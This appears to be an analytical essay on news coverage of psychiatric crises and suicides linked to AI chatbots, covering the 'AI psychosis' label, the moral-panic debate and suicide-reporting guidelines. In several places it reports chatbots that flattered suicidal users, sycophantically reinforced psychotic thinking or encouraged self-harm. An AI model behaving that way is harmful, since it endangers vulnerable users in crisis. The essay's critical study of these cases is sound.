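*Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) analyses 71 news articles about 36 cases in which someone had a psychiatric crisis after using a chatbot. The articles, found through Google, were published between September 2025 and January 2026.

The researchers recorded the main cause presented in 61 of the articles. This was the chatbot's behaviour in 45 articles and the company or its design choices in only 8. In the rest, the cause was mixed or unclear, or was a failure of regulation or of the platform.

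Readers of this coverage could still easily blame the companies. The researchers recorded one main cause for each article, but an article about a chatbot that flatters a suicidal user is also about a company's product. Where the researchers recorded the relevant information, 42 of 45 articles mentioned a lawsuit and 51 of 60 included a call for regulation.

Journalists described causation fairly carefully. They most often wrote that the chatbot had "allegedly" caused harm (33 of 61 articles) or had "contributed to" it (14), and only 5 articles used "caused". But just 4 of the 71 articles explicitly mentioned an alternative explanation. Readers can tell from "allegedly" that a claim is unproven, but not what else might have happened.

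Of 61 articles, 34 relied mainly on chat logs or screenshots, 8 on family testimony, and 7 on lawsuits. Only one relied mainly on police or medical records. About two-thirds quoted an expert, although lawyers and advocates often appeared alongside the clinicians. When the user has died, relatives and their lawyers may decide which messages a journalist sees, and OpenAI has objected to such selection in the Raine case. Articles often covered the company's side only briefly. Of 60 articles, 27 mentioned new safety measures and 17 reported that the company had not commented.

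The articles mostly described men or boys (51 of 71), and 21 were about minors. More than half gave no information about whether the person had a history of mental illness, and only 12 explicitly reported one. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) collected 185 accounts from users and people close to them, and about a third mentioned previous mental illness. The samples differ, but news coverage may often omit this history, sometimes for good reasons such as privacy.

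The coverage also presented the chatbot much more often as a friend or companion (39 articles) or a romantic or sexual partner (12) than as an authority or guide (4). People who follow this coverage may learn to worry about a lonely teenager's attachment to a chatbot and still not think to check its medical advice. But part of the imbalance comes from the study's subject, since a search for psychiatric crises wouldn't find a case like Ruth's.

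These figures count articles, and several articles could cover the same death. They also don't measure how dangerous chatbots are. The young person had died in 19 of the 21 articles about minors, but journalists rarely write about a teenager whose conversation with a chatbot ended harmlessly. Chung and colleagues suggest that lawsuits skew coverage further by giving journalists documents, named opponents and a ready-made story.

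### The label "AI psychosis"

News reports in 2025 made "AI psychosis" a familiar phrase. Psychiatric researchers now use it too, including Bergson and colleagues and Olisaeloka and colleagues. *What is 'AI Psychosis'?*, an essay on a personal website, describes how the phrase came to include, in everyday use, things that aren't clinical psychosis.

In *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, Nielsen and Osler (2026) give several reasons not to treat "AI psychosis" as a new disorder. One published definition is so broad that it would include someone whose anxiety and insomnia got worse after using a chatbot, without any loss of contact with reality. The label can also group patients by what their delusions are about, which is a poor guide to treatment. People with schizophrenia and people with Alzheimer's disease may both believe that their neighbours are spying on them, but they need different care.

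They also doubt that the phenomenon is new, since delusions about technology date back to at least 1810, when an account described a man who believed that a machine called an "air loom" was influencing him. In *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, Carlbring and Andersson (2025) agree that the risk has precedents. But a chatbot, unlike an air loom, can reply to its user, and Carlbring and Andersson accept that a sycophantic one may reinforce psychotic thinking.

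"AI-induced psychosis" is more of a problem because it implies that AI caused the psychosis. Nielsen and Osler compare it to saying "job loss psychosis", which would treat one event in a person's life as the whole explanation. Other terms imply less about the cause. Moore and colleagues prefer "AI delusions", which names a symptom instead of a diagnosis, and *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) mentions "AI-associated delusions", since most reported cases involve delusions, not hallucinations. A psychiatrist quoted in Slow Boring's *Chatbots may not be causing psychosis, but they’re probably making it worse* calls what he has seen in his patients "A.I.-aided psychosis".

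The objections are strong reasons not to use "AI psychosis" as a diagnosis, but weaker reasons to avoid it in research that defines its terms. Bergson and colleagues, for example, used the label but still grouped their patients by the chatbot's role.

Nielsen and Osler also see the phrase as politically useful because it gets public attention, which may be one of the few ways to put pressure on companies where there is little regulation. In their own example, though, the pressure had limited effect. After public criticism, OpenAI made ChatGPT less agreeable, but many users found it cold, and within weeks the company made it friendlier again.

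That attention may harm users. Nielsen and Osler worry that someone who is attached to a chatbot will, for fear of seeming psychotic, hide it from relatives and doctors, who are best placed to notice if something is wrong. Techdirt's *We Need A More Serious Discussion About Suicide And AI Chatbots* quotes a Reddit user who thought a television programme had made users of the companion app Nomi "look like kooks". The concern is reasonable, though neither source measures whether such labels stop people from seeking help.

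### Moral panic or accountability reporting?

In August 2025, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said he doubted that "AI psychosis" was a valid concept. He compared it to the moral panic (public alarm out of proportion to the danger) over earlier technologies such as social media, according to *White House AI czar David Sacks says 'AI psychosis' is similar to…* (2025). *A New Psychosis Consuming America*, an opinion piece in The American Spectator, argues that the same illness would appear if people read a doomsday cult's documents instead of using ChatGPT. But it grants that chatbots can magnify existing struggles and pose serious risks to children.

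Techdirt's *Before We Blame AI For Suicide* argues that journalists and lawyers who say a chatbot caused a death are claiming to know something that experts don't. It notes that psychiatrists often can't predict suicide even in patients they know well, and that about half of the people who die by suicide had denied suicidal intent in the preceding week or month. The article concedes that a chatbot could make things worse for someone already in crisis.

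This is a good argument against naming a single cause, but it doesn't show that chatbots had no part in these deaths. Doctors can't predict which smokers will get lung cancer either, yet they know that smoking contributes to it. But that knowledge comes from large studies that compared smokers with non-smokers, and nobody has similar evidence about chatbots and suicide.

The panic view has a precedent. In 2019, the British suicide-prevention charity Samaritans advised journalists not to name online games and challenges that people had linked to suicide and self-harm. According to HoldtheFrontPage's *Charity issues warning over journalists naming websites linked to suicide*, the charity knew of no officially confirmed evidence for the links, and false information had in some cases raised fears to extreme levels. The chatbot cases are different because there are often transcripts. Journalists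 can use these to establish that a chatbot gave dangerous replies and can ask what its maker knew, although they can't establish from a transcript why someone died.

Samaritans' *AI Chatbots Policy Briefing* states that chatbots have encouraged suicide and self-harm in some cases. In it, the charity asks the UK government to bring all AI chatbots under the Online Safety Act. Samaritans has also warned the press against exaggerated fears, so its concern about chatbots is hard to dismiss as part of a panic.

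The two sides partly answer different questions. Those who see a panic mostly ask whether chatbots cause psychosis or suicide, and they are right that the evidence doesn't justify many of the headlines. Those who defend the coverage mostly ask whether companies took reasonable care, which journalists can investigate without proving what caused a death. Critics can also point to benefits that the coverage leaves out. Techdirt cites a study in which more than 90% of the young people who used chatbots for mental health support found them helpful. That is a reason to report benefits as well as harms, but a chatbot that helps most users can still endanger a few.

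### How the coverage compares with suicide-reporting guidance

Some kinds of reporting on suicide are associated with further suicides, which researchers call the Werther effect. Samaritans' *Media Guidelines for Reporting Suicide* (2026) therefore ask journalists to leave out methods, avoid speculating about a "trigger" and take particular care when a young person has died. They also ask journalists to include where to find help, such as Samaritans' free helpline (116 123 in the UK). The American equivalent, *Best Practices and Recommendations for Reporting on Suicide*, suggests including the 988 lifeline.

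Chung and colleagues didn't score articles against such guidelines, but several of their findings bear on them:

| Guidance | What the 71 articles contained |
| --- | --- |
| Don't reduce a suicide to a single factor | 4 explicitly mentioned an alternative explanation |
| Tell readers where to find help | 18 included crisis resources |
| Avoid sensational headlines | 29 had alarmist headlines, and the researchers classed another 8 as moral panic |

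The comparison is a little unfair because not every article was about suicide, and a helpline number matters less in a story about a psychiatric hospitalisation. Poor adherence also isn't limited to chatbot stories. *A Scalable AI-Based System for Evaluating and Enhancing Responsible Media Coverage* (Levi-Belz and Elyoseph, 2026) describes adherence to the World Health Organization's guidelines as inconsistent worldwide.

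Older coverage seems to have handled causes better. Medical Xpress (2019) describes a study of American newspaper articles about the suicides of Kate Spade and Anthony Bourdain. The articles followed only about 7 of 14 guidelines on average, but all the newspapers avoided giving a single cause. The studies used different tests, though, and an article can avoid naming a single cause without mentioning any alternatives. Still, journalists covering a lawsuit over a chatbot have an unusual problem, since the story exists only because a family says it knows what contributed to the death.

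Both sets of guidelines advise against publishing what a suicide note says, and someone's last messages to a chatbot can be very similar to a note. But those messages may also be the best evidence that a company's safeguards failed. A journalist could often describe the failure without quoting the messages, for example by reporting that the chatbot continued a conversation it should have interrupted.

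Naming the product is easier to justify. It might lead a vulnerable reader to the chatbot, which was part of the concern about online games. But hundreds of millions of people already use ChatGPT, and journalists can't hold a company to account without naming it.

A headline such as "Family sues AI company over teenager's death" avoids most of these problems. It states the company's role in the dispute, makes clear that the family is making a claim, and gives no details of the death. The article still has to mention the teenager's earlier difficulties and the company's reply, because the headline suggests only one explanation.
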